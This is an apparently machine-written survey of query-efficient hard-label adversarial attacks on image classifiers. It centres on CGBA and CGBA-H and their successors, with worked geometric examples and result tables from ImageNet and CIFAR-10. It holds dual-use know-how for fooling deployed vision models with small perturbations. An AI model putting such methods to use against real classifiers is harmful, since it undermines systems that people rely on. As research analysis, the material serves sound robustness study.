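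On ImageNet, CGBA draws its samples from the 56×56 lowest frequencies, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. If projecting the normal vector onto that subspace halves its length, a sample typically moves 0.0001 along the normal vector, which equals the tolerance of the arc search. As in HopSkipJumpAttack, the search is therefore just precise enough for the samples to fall on both sides of the boundary. Unlike HopSkipJumpAttack, CGBA doesn't subtract the mean label, so an uneven split between the two labels harms its estimate more.

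The semicircular search takes about 19 queries at distance 40 and 14 at distance 2. The first round has only 30 samples, so the search uses about two fifths of that round's queries, but its share falls as later rounds take more samples. Including queries for both sampling and searching, CGBA completes about 10 rounds in 1,000 queries, 35 in 5,000 and just over 90 in 20,000. HopSkipJumpAttack completes 5, 16 and 42 rounds with the same budgets.

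### Why a round cannot increase the distance

As with SurFree, no point on the circle is farther from the source than the current boundary point, so a bad estimate of the normal cannot increase the distance from the source, though it can waste queries.

The search also always finds a boundary point, because the arc begins at the current boundary point, which is adversarial, and ends at the source, which is not. The label must therefore change somewhere in between, and the trial angles in step 3 eventually reach a point with the correct label.

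A step can leave the perturbation practically unchanged, although Reza and colleagues say that the new boundary point always has a smaller one. For example, if v points to the wrong side of a flat boundary, the whole arc beyond the starting point has the correct label, and the bisection returns to where it began. SurFree guards against this by testing both sides. CGBA relies on the sign of the estimate, which is rarely wrong on a flat boundary even with 30 samples.

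### The flat-boundary example with three searches

In the flat-boundary example, the attacker starts from (1, √3), at distance 2, and the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. With an exact normal vector, the point CGBA tests at 45° is adversarial and the point at 67.5° is not, so the bisection finds the crossing between them at 60°, which is the point (1, 0).

With an alignment of 0.3, suppose that the error in the estimate is perpendicular to both the normal vector and the current direction. The true normal vector then has a component of 0.5 along u and 0.228 along v, so the nearest boundary point in the search plane is at distance

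1/√(0.5² + 0.228²) = 1.82.

CGBA finds this point by turning 24.5°. The table compares the result with the other two ways of using the same estimate.

| Alignment of the estimate | Line search from the source (qFool, GeoDA) | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.155 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 2.73 | 1.999 |

The figures are distances from the source after one round. They assume a flat boundary, exact searches, the same kind of error in every estimate, and a HopSkipJumpAttack step of length 2, as in its first round. Its later steps are shorter.

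CGBA's advantage in the table does not depend on these particular numbers. The line search and the steps in HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack all stay in the plane of u and η. On a flat boundary, CGBA finds the nearest boundary point in that plane, so none of the others can get closer with the same estimate.

The row for 0.02 is the most realistic early in an attack. With 30 samples in a 9,408-dimensional subspace that holds half of the normal vector's length, the alignment is about 0.02. At distance 2, CGBA gains almost nothing from such an estimate, but the other two searches end up farther away than they started.

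### Searching along a curved boundary

In the earlier example of an adversarial disc with radius 1 and centre (2, 0), a line search along the exact normal at (1.2, 0.6) misses the disc. CGBA's arc from the same point leaves the disc at (1.02, −0.22). This reduces the distance from 1.342 to 1.048, close to the minimum of 1.

In their supplementary analysis, Reza and colleagues study a boundary shaped like a parabola,

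y = x²/(4p) + h,

with the source at the origin and the adversarial region above the curve. The nearest boundary point is (0, h). A small p gives a sharply curved boundary, while a very large p gives a nearly flat one, on which both searches find the optimum in one round.

In an extreme case, the line from the source only just touches the parabola at the current boundary point, at an angle δ to the horizontal axis. A line search along the exact normal vector then reaches the parabola only if δ is at most 45°. At exactly 45°, the search leads from the current boundary point (2h, 2h) to (−2h, 2h). Both points are 2.83h from the source, so the attacker makes no progress, and the next search leads back to the first point.

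From the same starting point, CGBA's arc crosses the parabola at (−0.41h, 1.04h), 60% closer at a distance of 1.12h. The published equation for this crossing has a sign error that leaves it with no real solution, but the stated crossing is correct. Above 45°, the arc search still finds a boundary point, but the line search does not.

The parabola covers only boundaries that bulge towards the source, but the arc search also beats the line search in at least one case where the boundary bends the other way. In the example used for GeoDA, where the boundary curves around the source with a radius of 10, the arc search ends at distance 1.004 and the line search at 1.015.

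Reza and colleagues also compared the two searches on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They estimated the normal vector at the same first boundary point with different numbers of queries, up to 500, and ran both searches with each estimate. The arc search gave a clearly smaller median perturbation at every number of queries. This is the paper's cleanest evidence for the arc, because the two methods differed only in the search.

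The arc search doesn't find the best point in the plane when the boundary is curved. In the parabola example it stops 12% short of the optimum, and it falls further short in narrow adversarial regions. Reza and colleagues designed CGBA-H for such regions, which they found mainly in targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, they plotted the boundary in the search plane for five images and found low curvature, but five images are too few to show how often this holds.

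### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of four networks. Reza and colleagues report these median l2 perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | ResNet-50, 20,000 queries | ViT, 1,000 queries | ViT, 5,000 queries | ViT, 20,000 queries |
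|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 26.41 | 5.87 | 2.74 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 28.14 | 6.30 | 2.82 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | 15.39 | 5.84 | 3.38 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | 8.86 | 6.24 | 5.65 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 14.96 | 4.11 | 1.61 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 10.62 | 1.83 | 0.78 |

On ResNet-50, CGBA had the smallest median perturbation at all three query budgets. Its median of 0.59 after 20,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of 0.4 brightness steps per pixel value. CGBA needed about half as many queries as SurFree to reach the same perturbation. Its median was 2.55 after 2,500 queries and 0.86 after 10,000, slightly smaller than SurFree's after 5,000 and 20,000. After 5,000 queries, CGBA's median was below HopSkipJumpAttack's final median.

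At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack was close to CGBA on most networks, clearly ahead of it on ViT, and marginally ahead on ResNet-101, at 7.83 compared with 7.89. CGBA-H had a slightly smaller median than CGBA on all four networks, so the paper's claim that CGBA and CGBA-H outperform all baselines is true at this budget only if the attacker can choose between the two. On VGG-16, SurFree and GeoDA were both ahead of Triangle Attack at 1,000 queries. Triangle Attack almost stopped improving after that, and by 2,500 queries on ResNet-50 it had reached only 5.58, compared with 4.42 for SurFree and 4.72 for GeoDA.

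ViT was harder to fool than ResNet-50, especially at first. CGBA's median perturbation was 76% larger on ViT after 1,000 queries and 32% larger after 20,000. CGBA's lead over SurFree grew on ViT as well, from 29% at 1,000 queries to 55% at 5,000, then slipped to 52% at 20,000.

Reza and colleagues also plot success rates at their untargeted threshold of 2.5. They don't give percentages, but the medians show roughly where each curve passes 50%. On ResNet-50, CGBA passed 50% shortly after 2,500 queries and SurFree shortly after 5,000. HopSkipJumpAttack needed about 10,000, and GeoDA somewhere between 10,000 and 15,000. Triangle Attack was still below 50% at 20,000. On ViT, only CGBA, CGBA-H and SurFree passed 50% within 20,000 queries.

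The area under each curve of median perturbation size against queries gives a similar ranking. Averaged over 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median was 1.86 for CGBA, 2.73 for SurFree and 4.33 for HopSkipJumpAttack. The published area for GeoDA, 129,362, is probably an error. It would require the median to average about 70 over the first 1,000 queries, but the paper's plot of the medians starts at around 50.

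GeoDA also did worse in the 2023 test than in its own paper. Rahmati and colleagues had reported a median of 1.01 after 20,000 queries with low-frequency sampling on ResNet-50, compared with 2.20 in the 2023 test. HopSkipJumpAttack's results in the two papers differ by only a few percent, so different photographs are unlikely to explain the gap. This makes CGBA's lead over GeoDA less certain than its lead over HopSkipJumpAttack or SurFree.

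In one attack shown in the paper, a photograph of a gray whale is altered until the network classifies it as a "stole". The perturbation shrinks from 7.26 after 500 queries to 2.55 after 5,000. In other examples, attacks on different networks produce visibly different perturbations of the same source image. Reza and colleagues infer that an adversarial image made for one network doesn't directly transfer to another, but they do not test the images on the other networks.

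### Does CGBA refute the case against estimating the normal vector?

Maho and colleagues had argued that an attacker with few queries should not use them to estimate the normal vector. Reza and colleagues write that they "refute this claim" with CGBA.

In the flat-boundary example at distance 2, SurFree needs about 63 random directions, or 400 to 600 queries, to shorten the perturbation by 1%, if the 9,408-dimensional subspace contains the whole normal vector. CGBA needs about 134 samples for the same gain, plus about 15 queries for a single search. Each sample contributes about half as much as a fully searched random direction, but it takes one query instead of six to ten.

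The estimate also helps farther from the source. At distance 20, one CGBA round with 30 samples takes about 50 queries and reduces the distance to 14.9. SurFree can search five to eight directions with the same number of queries, which reduces the distance to between 17.3 and 18.2.

SurFree probably beat HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA and QEBA at small budgets in 2020 because those attacks made poor use of their estimates and could move farther from the original image when an estimate aligned poorly with the true normal. Maho and colleagues dropped the estimate and changed the search at the same time, so their tests could not separate the two effects. CGBA keeps SurFree's circle and brings back the estimate, so it better tests whether the estimate is worth its queries.

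The main experiment is still not perfectly controlled, because CGBA and SurFree sampled different subspaces. In a smaller test with five matched levels of frequency reduction, CGBA had the smaller median in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was at 1,000 queries with most frequencies included. SurFree also had a negligible lead at 1,000 queries on one of two CIFAR-10 networks.

The refutation is therefore convincing from about 2,500 queries upwards, but weaker below that. SurFree's clearest lead in its own paper was at 500 queries, and Reza and colleagues report medians only from 1,000. At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack, which also doesn't estimate a normal vector, matched or beat CGBA on two of the four networks. An attacker with only a few hundred queries might still do better by searching random planes.

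### Dynamic curvature estimation, 2025

Researchers later built new attacks on CGBA and used it as a baseline. Duwe (2026) still included it among the attacks compared in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*.

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, kept CGBA's plane and arc but added a second search that accounts for curvature. Sun first measured the angle between the estimated normal and the boundary's actual normal within the search plane. On a CIFAR-10 network, with CGBA's setting of 30 initial samples, the typical error was about 40°. It rose to 48° with 10 samples and fell only to 38° with 40.

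The flat-boundary example predicts errors of this size. At an alignment of 0.3, the estimate points 81° away from the current direction, while the best direction in the plane is only 24.5° away. CGBA tolerates this error because it uses the estimate to define the plane and the side to search, not to set the angle. Sun therefore calculates the curvature from boundary points, without the estimated normal vector.

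After the arc search, the attacker knows two boundary points in the plane, the old one and the new one. Sun assumes that the boundary between them is part of a circle. Many circles pass through two points, and each has its own point nearest to the source. Together these nearest points form a curve. With distances measured in units of the current perturbation size, the curve is

(tan γ cos θ − sin θ)r² − r tan γ + sin θ = 0,

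where r is the distance from the source, θ the angle from the current direction and γ the angle by which the arc search turned. A binary search along this curve finds where the label changes. This gives both a better boundary point and an estimate of the curvature.

In the disc example, the arc search turns 38.7° and reaches distance 1.048. The second search then ends at (1, 0), the exact optimum, because the boundary is a circle. The curvature formula gives 1.34, which is the current distance of 1.342 divided by the disc's radius of 1.

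Sun's formula measures curvature relative to the current distance. For untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network, Sun's averages correspond to a radius of curvature roughly one to eight times that distance, depending on which logarithm the paper uses. The boundary in the search plane is therefore far from flat at the scale of the attack, which helps explain why an arc works better than a straight line.

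The second search requires extra queries, so Sun's attack, CDBA, uses it selectively. The attacker stops the arc search early, at 1,000 times the final tolerance, and tests one point on the new curve. They continue along the curve if that point is adversarial and finish the arc search if it isn't. A setting, α, moves the curve closer to a straight line to the source. Sun found that following the exact curve sometimes led into a local minimum, and used α = 0.75 for the best results.

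CDBA improves only slightly on CGBA-H, the version of CGBA intended for targeted attacks. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, CDBA reached a mean l2 perturbation of 62.8 after 1,000 queries. This was 30% smaller than CGBA's 89.1 but less than 2% smaller than CGBA-H's 63.9. With α = 1, which follows the curve exactly, CDBA finished slightly behind CGBA-H at 64.2. Sun does not compare the attacks in the untargeted setting.

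### TtBA: two thirds of the way to the bridge, 2025

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, also search in the plane of the current direction and the normal vector, but they choose the turn differently. They mix the two directions with a weight k, where a larger k turns the new direction further towards the normal vector. They then use binary search to find k_bridge, the weight at which the boundary is exactly as far away as it was in the current direction.

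On many boundaries, the distance falls and then rises as the line turns, so the best direction lies between these two equally distant directions. On a flat boundary, it bisects the angle between them. Wang and colleagues observed that a weight of two thirds of k_bridge gives a nearly optimal direction. This rule is empirical, so its usefulness depends on how similar the boundaries of different classifiers are.

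With CGBA, the attacker always searches for the boundary crossing along a circle, which is the best curve if the boundary is flat. TtBA instead uses a second boundary point to judge where the minimum lies. Wang and colleagues tested TtBA on five image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and claim that it outperforms leading untargeted and targeted attacks on most of the datasets and networks. That claim is qualitative and does not establish a margin over CGBA.

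### CGBA's search inside an autoencoder, 2026

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (LGC) runs CGBA's algorithm in the latent space of an autoencoder instead of in image space. An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that turns the latent vector back into an image. The attacker encodes the source image, then estimates the normal vector and searches a semicircle in the latent space, using the same schedule of growing batches and the same trial angles as CGBA.

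The decoder doesn't reproduce an image exactly, so using its output directly would add blur. The attacker therefore decodes both the source's latent vector z₀ and the altered one z, and adds only the difference to the source image:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G is the decoder. If z equals z₀, the result is the original image.

The paper argues that using differences raises the number of dimensions available to the search from k to as many as 2k. Its theorem gives only an upper limit on the dimension of the set of differences between any two decoded images. In an attack on one source, z₀ is fixed and only z can vary, so the possible images are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which still has at most k dimensions. Adding only the difference cancels most of the decoder's errors, which better explains the improved images.

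Moving to the latent space also weakens CGBA's guarantee. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to z₀ as the current latent boundary point, but the decoder is nonlinear, so a smaller change in the latent vector can produce a larger change in the image.

The paper reports large gains in how similar the altered image looks to the source. It measures similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features, where lower means more similar. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, LGC averaged an SSIM of 0.996 and an LPIPS of 0.017, compared with 0.824 and 0.217 for CGBA. On ViT the gap was much smaller, with an SSIM of 0.994 for LGC and 0.981 for CGBA.

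CGBA's average SSIM of 0.892 on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries looks surprisingly poor. In the test by Reza and colleagues, its median l2 perturbation at that budget was 0.86, a typical change of about half a brightness step, which should leave an SSIM of about 0.99 or higher. Either CGBA did very badly on a minority of images, or it ran under less favourable conditions than in its own paper. HopSkipJumpAttack scored higher, at 0.936, although its l2 perturbations in the 2023 test were nearly three times as large as CGBA's.

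For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the paper claims perturbations six times smaller than state-of-the-art attacks produce. Its targeted attack begins by encoding an adjusted image of the target class. If the result does not belong to that class, the attacker corrects its latent vector with up to 50 steps of gradient-based optimisation on a classification loss. This requires a classifier's gradients, which a hard-label attacker cannot get from the victim's labels. Where the attack used this step, it was not purely hard-label, and its results are not directly comparable with CGBA's.

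## Targeted attacks: curved boundaries and the choice of starting image

CGBA's arc search works best when the attacker accepts any wrong label. It starts slowly in targeted attacks, which require a particular label. After 1,000 queries in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, its median perturbation was larger than HopSkipJumpAttack's. Reza and colleagues therefore designed a second version, CGBA-H, for targeted attacks.

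A targeted attacker on ImageNet must reach the region of one particular class, while an untargeted attacker can use any of 999 wrong classes, the nearest of which is usually close to the source image. A targeted attack's first boundary point is typically at an l2 distance of about 85 from the source, or 56 brightness steps per pixel value. After 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, the best targeted median distance was 4.03, nearly seven times the best untargeted median.

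The target class is also hard to find without an example of it. Yuan and colleagues tested directions that move every pixel value in the source image by the same amount, up or down, towards its value in another photograph. On ImageNet, only 0.5% of these directions reached the target class when the other photograph showed a different class, compared with 10.1% when it showed the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 21.5% and 38.7%.

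### Cross-sections of the boundary

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five random source images in untargeted attacks and five random pairs of images in targeted ones. At the first boundary point, they used 400 queries to estimate the normal vector. They then took the line from the source to that point, rotated it about the source step by step towards the estimated normal, and marked where the label changed. The boundary bends little in the untargeted plots, but in the targeted plots it bends sharply and encloses a narrow adversarial region.

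Five pairs are too few to show how common such regions are, and each plot shows only one slice. With 400 samples in a 9,408-dimensional subspace that holds half of the normal vector's length, the alignment is about 0.08, so the slice contains little of the true normal vector. But CGBA searches these planes, so the boundary's shape in them matters to the attack even if it looks different in other planes.

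### How CGBA-H searches a narrow region

CGBA-H estimates the normal vector as CGBA does and tests points on the same semicircle, but in a different order. Let θ be the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal vector.

1. Test the point on the semicircle at an angle of θ/2 from the current direction, then at θ/4, θ/8 and so on.
2. Stop at the first point that has the target label.
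3. Use binary search on the straight line from that point to the source. The crossing becomes the next boundary point.

Poor estimates are nearly perpendicular to the current direction, so both attacks usually begin at about 45°. CGBA then tries larger angles until it leaves the adversarial region. CGBA-H instead tries smaller angles until it is inside the region, then moves towards the source.

Suppose the target class occupies a wedge with its tip at distance 1 from the source, opening away from the source at an angle of 20°. The current boundary point is on the upper edge, at distance 4.99, and the attacker knows the exact normal vector there. CGBA follows the arc across the wedge and stops at the lower edge, at distance 4.80. CGBA-H fails its tests at 44° and 22° but succeeds at 11°. The line from that point to the source stays inside the wedge until distance 1.42.

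On a flat boundary, CGBA-H ends somewhat farther from the source than CGBA. In the earlier example with an exact normal vector, CGBA-H tests 30° and ends at distance 1.155, while CGBA reaches the optimum of 1. With an alignment of 0.3, the distances are nearly equal, 1.825 for CGBA-H and 1.820 for CGBA. Like CGBA, CGBA-H cannot increase the distance, because its final search only moves closer to the source.

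*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (LGC) suggests that whether CGBA's arc search or CGBA-H's angle-halving search works better depends on the space being searched. In pixel space, after 10,000 targeted queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average SSIM was 0.634 for CGBA-H and 0.326 for CGBA. In the autoencoder's latent space, it was 0.960 for the arc search and 0.930 for the angle-halving search, and the arc search had the higher SSIM on every network and at every budget in the targeted tests. A region that is narrow in pixel space may be wider along the changes a decoder can produce, although the paper does not measure this.

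### Targeted results on ResNet-50

Reza and colleagues gave every attack the same random starting image for each of 1,000 pairs. These are the median l2 perturbation sizes.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 31.94 | 16.95 | 7.87 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
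| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA-H had the smallest median at every reported budget on all four ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, its median was only 1% smaller than that of AHA (Adaptive History-driven Attack) at 1,000 queries, but half as large at 20,000.

AHA is the fairest comparison with CGBA-H in the table, because both sampled from a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack sampled from the full space, so part of CGBA-H's lead over them comes from the subspace. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, CGBA-H and AHA were close at 1,000 queries for every subspace size. At 10,000 queries, CGBA-H was clearly ahead except with the smallest subspace, where the two were level.

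### AHA: learning from past queries

Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but changed how the attacker draws the noise. In AHA, the attacker draws the noise η around a mean μ instead of zero and updates μ after every query:

- after a success, μ ← (1 − γ)μ + γη
- after a failure, μ ← (1 − γ)μ − γη

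With γ = 0.01, a query's influence halves after about 69 more queries. The update relies on the boundary being nearly flat, so that a direction that worked recently should work again, as should the opposite of one that failed. It is a running version of the signed sum that qFool and HopSkipJumpAttack use to estimate the normal vector, but AHA's queries also move the image, while those attacks stay in one place during the estimate.

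In an ablation on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the mean l2 perturbation was 6.20 when the attacker learned from all queries, 6.95 when they learned only from failures and 7.47 when they learned only from successes. More than 70% of the queries failed, so failures provided most of the information. This supports the earlier objection that the Boundary Attack wastes its rejected proposals. Removing the subspace made a larger difference, raising the mean to 10.82.

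The attacker also adjusts the size of the step towards the source. Every 30 queries, they average the ratio of the actual to the expected reduction in distance and multiply the step by (r + 0.8)², where r is that average. If every query fails, r is zero and the step shrinks by 36%.

On 100 pairs, AHA's mean was 6.20, compared with 8.24 for the evolutionary attack, 8.45 for SurFree and about 12 for HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA. But the result depends heavily on the constant in the step rule, which Li and colleagues chose by experiment. Lowering the constant from 0.8 to 0.7 raised AHA's mean to 8.33, slightly worse than the evolutionary attack's.

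AHA also levels off early. In the test by Reza and colleagues, it improved only from 8.76 to 8.23 between 15,000 and 20,000 queries. A restricted subspace could explain this on ImageNet, but the random walk itself probably stalls too, because AHA made no progress after 7,500 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, where the attacks searched all directions.

### Why plain CGBA overtakes the baselines late

After 1,000 queries, CGBA had reduced the typical starting perturbation only from 85 to 79. It overtook HopSkipJumpAttack by 10,000 queries and AHA by 15,000, and finished second. Its median averaged over the whole run was 27.9, the largest in the table, compared with 17.1 for CGBA-H. CGBA is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who may have to stop early.

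Reza and colleagues attribute the late recovery to the shrinking distance to the source. The diameter of CGBA's semicircle equals that distance, so the same boundary looks flatter as the attack gets closer. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 20 bends strongly across a semicircle 80 wide but only slightly across one 5 wide. On the smaller semicircle, the arc search is nearly as accurate as on a flat boundary.

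The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. On the ResNet, CGBA was well behind CGBA-H after 1,000 targeted queries, with a median of 2.01 compared with 1.26, but slightly ahead from 7,500 queries onwards. Reza and colleagues suggest that each target region is wider because there are only ten classes. They did not measure the curvature as the attack progressed, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

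### Choosing among 50 starting images

If distance causes much of the early trouble, a closer starting point should help. Most targeted attacks use one random image of the target class. Reza and colleagues also tried a procedure that uses several:

1. Search the line from the source to the first target image for a boundary point, and record its distance.
2. For each other target image, test one point on the line towards it, at the shortest distance found so far.
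3. If that point has the target label, use binary search to find a closer boundary point and record the new distance. If it does not, move on to the next image.

Using 50 images instead of one adds around 110 queries to the usual 20 and reduces the starting perturbation, about 85 with one image, by more than 30. The number of added queries is close to a simple estimate. Each of the other 49 images needs one test, and if the images come in random order, about 3.5 of them should give a shorter distance than all earlier images. Each of those also needs a search of up to 20 queries, which brings the total to roughly 120 added queries.

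CGBA-H needs 1,000 queries to reach a median perturbation of 56 from a single image, while an attacker with 50 images gets below 55 after about 130 queries. Both CGBA and CGBA-H then converge faster, and the procedure would work equally well with HopSkipJumpAttack or AHA. However, it requires 50 photographs of the target class, and the main results above do not use it.

The benefit of a closer starting image may not last. In the qFool test on nine target images, a closer start did not reliably give a smaller perturbation after about 100,000 queries.

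### TEA: moving the smooth areas first

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, also focus on the first several hundred queries, but their Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) needs only one target image. They assume that the classifier relies heavily on edges to recognise the target class, so TEA changes the image's smoother areas first. It does not use the boundary's geometry.

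The attacker finds the edges in the target image with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, and blurs the result into a mask M with values near 1 at edges and near 0 elsewhere. They then move the whole image towards the source x:

x′ ← x′ + α(x − x′)(1 − M), applied to each pixel value.

The steps grow by 10% after each success, and this stage ends at the first failure. In one example, which moved a photograph of a bee-eater towards one of a spoonbill, this stage reduced the distance by about 20% in 15 queries.

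Next, the attacker picks random square patches where the two images still differ strongly. The attacker brings the pixel values in each patch closer to the source's, changing the centre most so that the border does not create a new edge, and keeps the change if the network still returns the target label. After 25 failed changes in a row, the attacker switches to CGBA-H. The switch came after 554 to 602 queries on average, depending on the network.

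Swaminathan and Akgün compared the attacks on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. For each pair, every attack used the same source and target images, and so the same starting image. These are the median l2 perturbation sizes on ResNet-50.

| Queries | CGBA-H | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.82 | 52.07 | 41.11 |
| 2,500 | 39.70 | 33.17 | 29.75 |
| 5,000 | 22.84 | 18.39 | 18.34 |
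| 10,000 | 10.21 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| 20,000 | 4.19 | 6.45 | 4.01 |

TEA's median perturbation was 30% smaller than CGBA-H's at 1,000 queries but only 4% smaller at 20,000. On a vision transformer, TEA ended with a perturbation 7% larger than CGBA-H's. TEA therefore mainly helps attackers who can make few queries. It needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance between the two images by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest.

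CGBA-H's medians are close to those in its own paper, which makes this comparison credible. But HopSkipJumpAttack's median was still 79.6 after 20,000 queries, ten times its median in the CGBA paper, so it probably did not run properly here. The columns for CGBA, CGBA-H and AHA also appear to be in the wrong order in the ResNet-50 results for 300 to 500 queries.

Swaminathan and Akgün did not test TEA against the 50-image start. TEA reached a median of 53.0 after 300 queries, about what the 50-image procedure reaches after 130. The two papers used different image pairs, but an attacker who has 50 target images may not need TEA for this first stage.

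### GuidedRay: finding a direction under the l∞ norm

In the l2 attacks above, the line from the source to a target image always ends in the target region. An l∞ attacker who searches over signs, as in RayS, has no such guarantee. Keeping only the signs of the difference between the two images discards how much each pixel must change, so the resulting line may miss the target region.

GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues' attack, tries many such lines. The attacker alters a target image by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. They compute the signs of the difference between the altered image and the source, then test one point on the resulting line, at the same l2 distance from the source as the altered image. If the point has the target label, they locate the boundary by binary search and continue with RayS's block flips. Otherwise, they try another direction.

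Yuan and colleagues tested a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l∞ limit of 0.2. They gave every attack the same target image, except RayS, which does not use one. GuidedRay succeeded on 17.1% of images within 500 queries, 24.6% within 1,000 and 40.2% within 5,000. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 15.0%, 18.3% and 35.5% at the same limits, and RayS succeeded on none.

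Most of GuidedRay's failures come from the first stage. With one target image, it found a usable direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, barely more than its final success rate. Using ten target images raised the success rate at 5,000 queries to 71.4%, and using thirty raised it to 77.4%. Variety matters too, since giving RayS a single direction based on a target image improved it only modestly on CIFAR-100.

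The paper also reports that the one-point test accepted 47.2% of unaltered target directions on ImageNet. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that reached the target class when the researchers checked 200 points along each line, or with the 42.0% found after thousands of attempts.

Yuan and colleagues did not compare GuidedRay with CGBA or CGBA-H, and their results cannot replace such a comparison. A limit of 0.2 lets every pixel value change by up to 51 brightness steps, which allows an l2 perturbation of up to 77.6. That is close to the perturbation size at which targeted l2 attacks start, and nearly twenty times CGBA-H's median on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries.

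## How far the published query counts can be compared

After 20,000 untargeted queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation is 0.84 in the paper by Chen and colleagues and 1.79 in the CGBA paper by Reza and colleagues. The field's apparent progress depends on which number we use. CGBA's median after the same number of queries was 0.59, which is 67% smaller than 1.79 but only 30% smaller than 0.84. SurFree's median in the CGBA test, 0.97, would look worse than HopSkipJumpAttack's original result.

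The two papers also disagree in the other direction. These are HopSkipJumpAttack's median l2 perturbation sizes in both.

| Test | Paper | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | CGBA | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| ImageNet, targeted | CGBA | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
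| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | CGBA | 0.531 | 0.203 | 0.140 |

The choice of images is the most likely cause of the gap on ImageNet, where Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten classes and Reza and colleagues used 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, where both used 1,000 images, their results are within 8% of each other, although they attacked different networks. If Reza and colleagues had run the attack badly, it should also have done worse in the targeted test, but it did better there than Chen and colleagues reported.

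A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose perturbation sizes vary from image to image by a typical factor of 2.7. The median of 100 unrelated images would typically be off by about 13%, far too little to explain a twofold gap. But photographs of the same class may be similarly easy or hard to attack. If images from ten classes were only as informative as ten unrelated images, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.5, and a twofold gap would not be very surprising. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench*, a common benchmark for black-box attacks, that images far from the boundary take more queries with many different attacks, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them.

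The networks may also differ. Reza and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from PyTorch, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as pre-trained. Networks with the same architecture but different weights have different decision boundaries.

Rahmati and colleagues had measured 1.85 for HopSkipJumpAttack on 350 photographs, close to the figure in the CGBA paper. The outlier is therefore 0.84, although Rahmati also worked on both of the other papers.

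### What else differs between the papers

The table lists the main ImageNet test in six of the papers.

| Attack | Images and network | Directions sampled | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100 images, ResNet-50 | All | Median l2 and l∞ size |
| GeoDA | 350 images, ResNet-50 | All, or low frequencies | Median l2 and l∞ size |
| QEBA | 50 pairs, ResNet-18 | 9,408 of 150,528 | Share of pairs below an MSE threshold |
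| SurFree | 350 images, ResNet-18 | Half the frequencies of each 8×8 block | Share of images below an l2 threshold |
| Triangle Attack | 200 images, several networks | Lowest 10% of frequencies | Share of images below a root MSE threshold |
| CGBA | 1,000 images, four networks | 9,408 of 150,528 | Median l2 size |

The starting points differ too. Chen and colleagues blend the source with more and more noise until the label changes, while an untargeted CGBA attack searches along a random direction. Comparisons within a paper are usually fair because every attack gets the same start, but across papers an attack can look better because it started closer to the source, especially at small query budgets.

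Thresholds vary even within a paper. Reza and colleagues set them at 0.3 for untargeted and 2.5 for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and at 2.5 and 12 on ImageNet. Per pixel value, the untargeted thresholds are similar, at 1.4 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet, but the targeted threshold is looser on CIFAR-10, at 11.5 steps compared with 7.9 on ImageNet.

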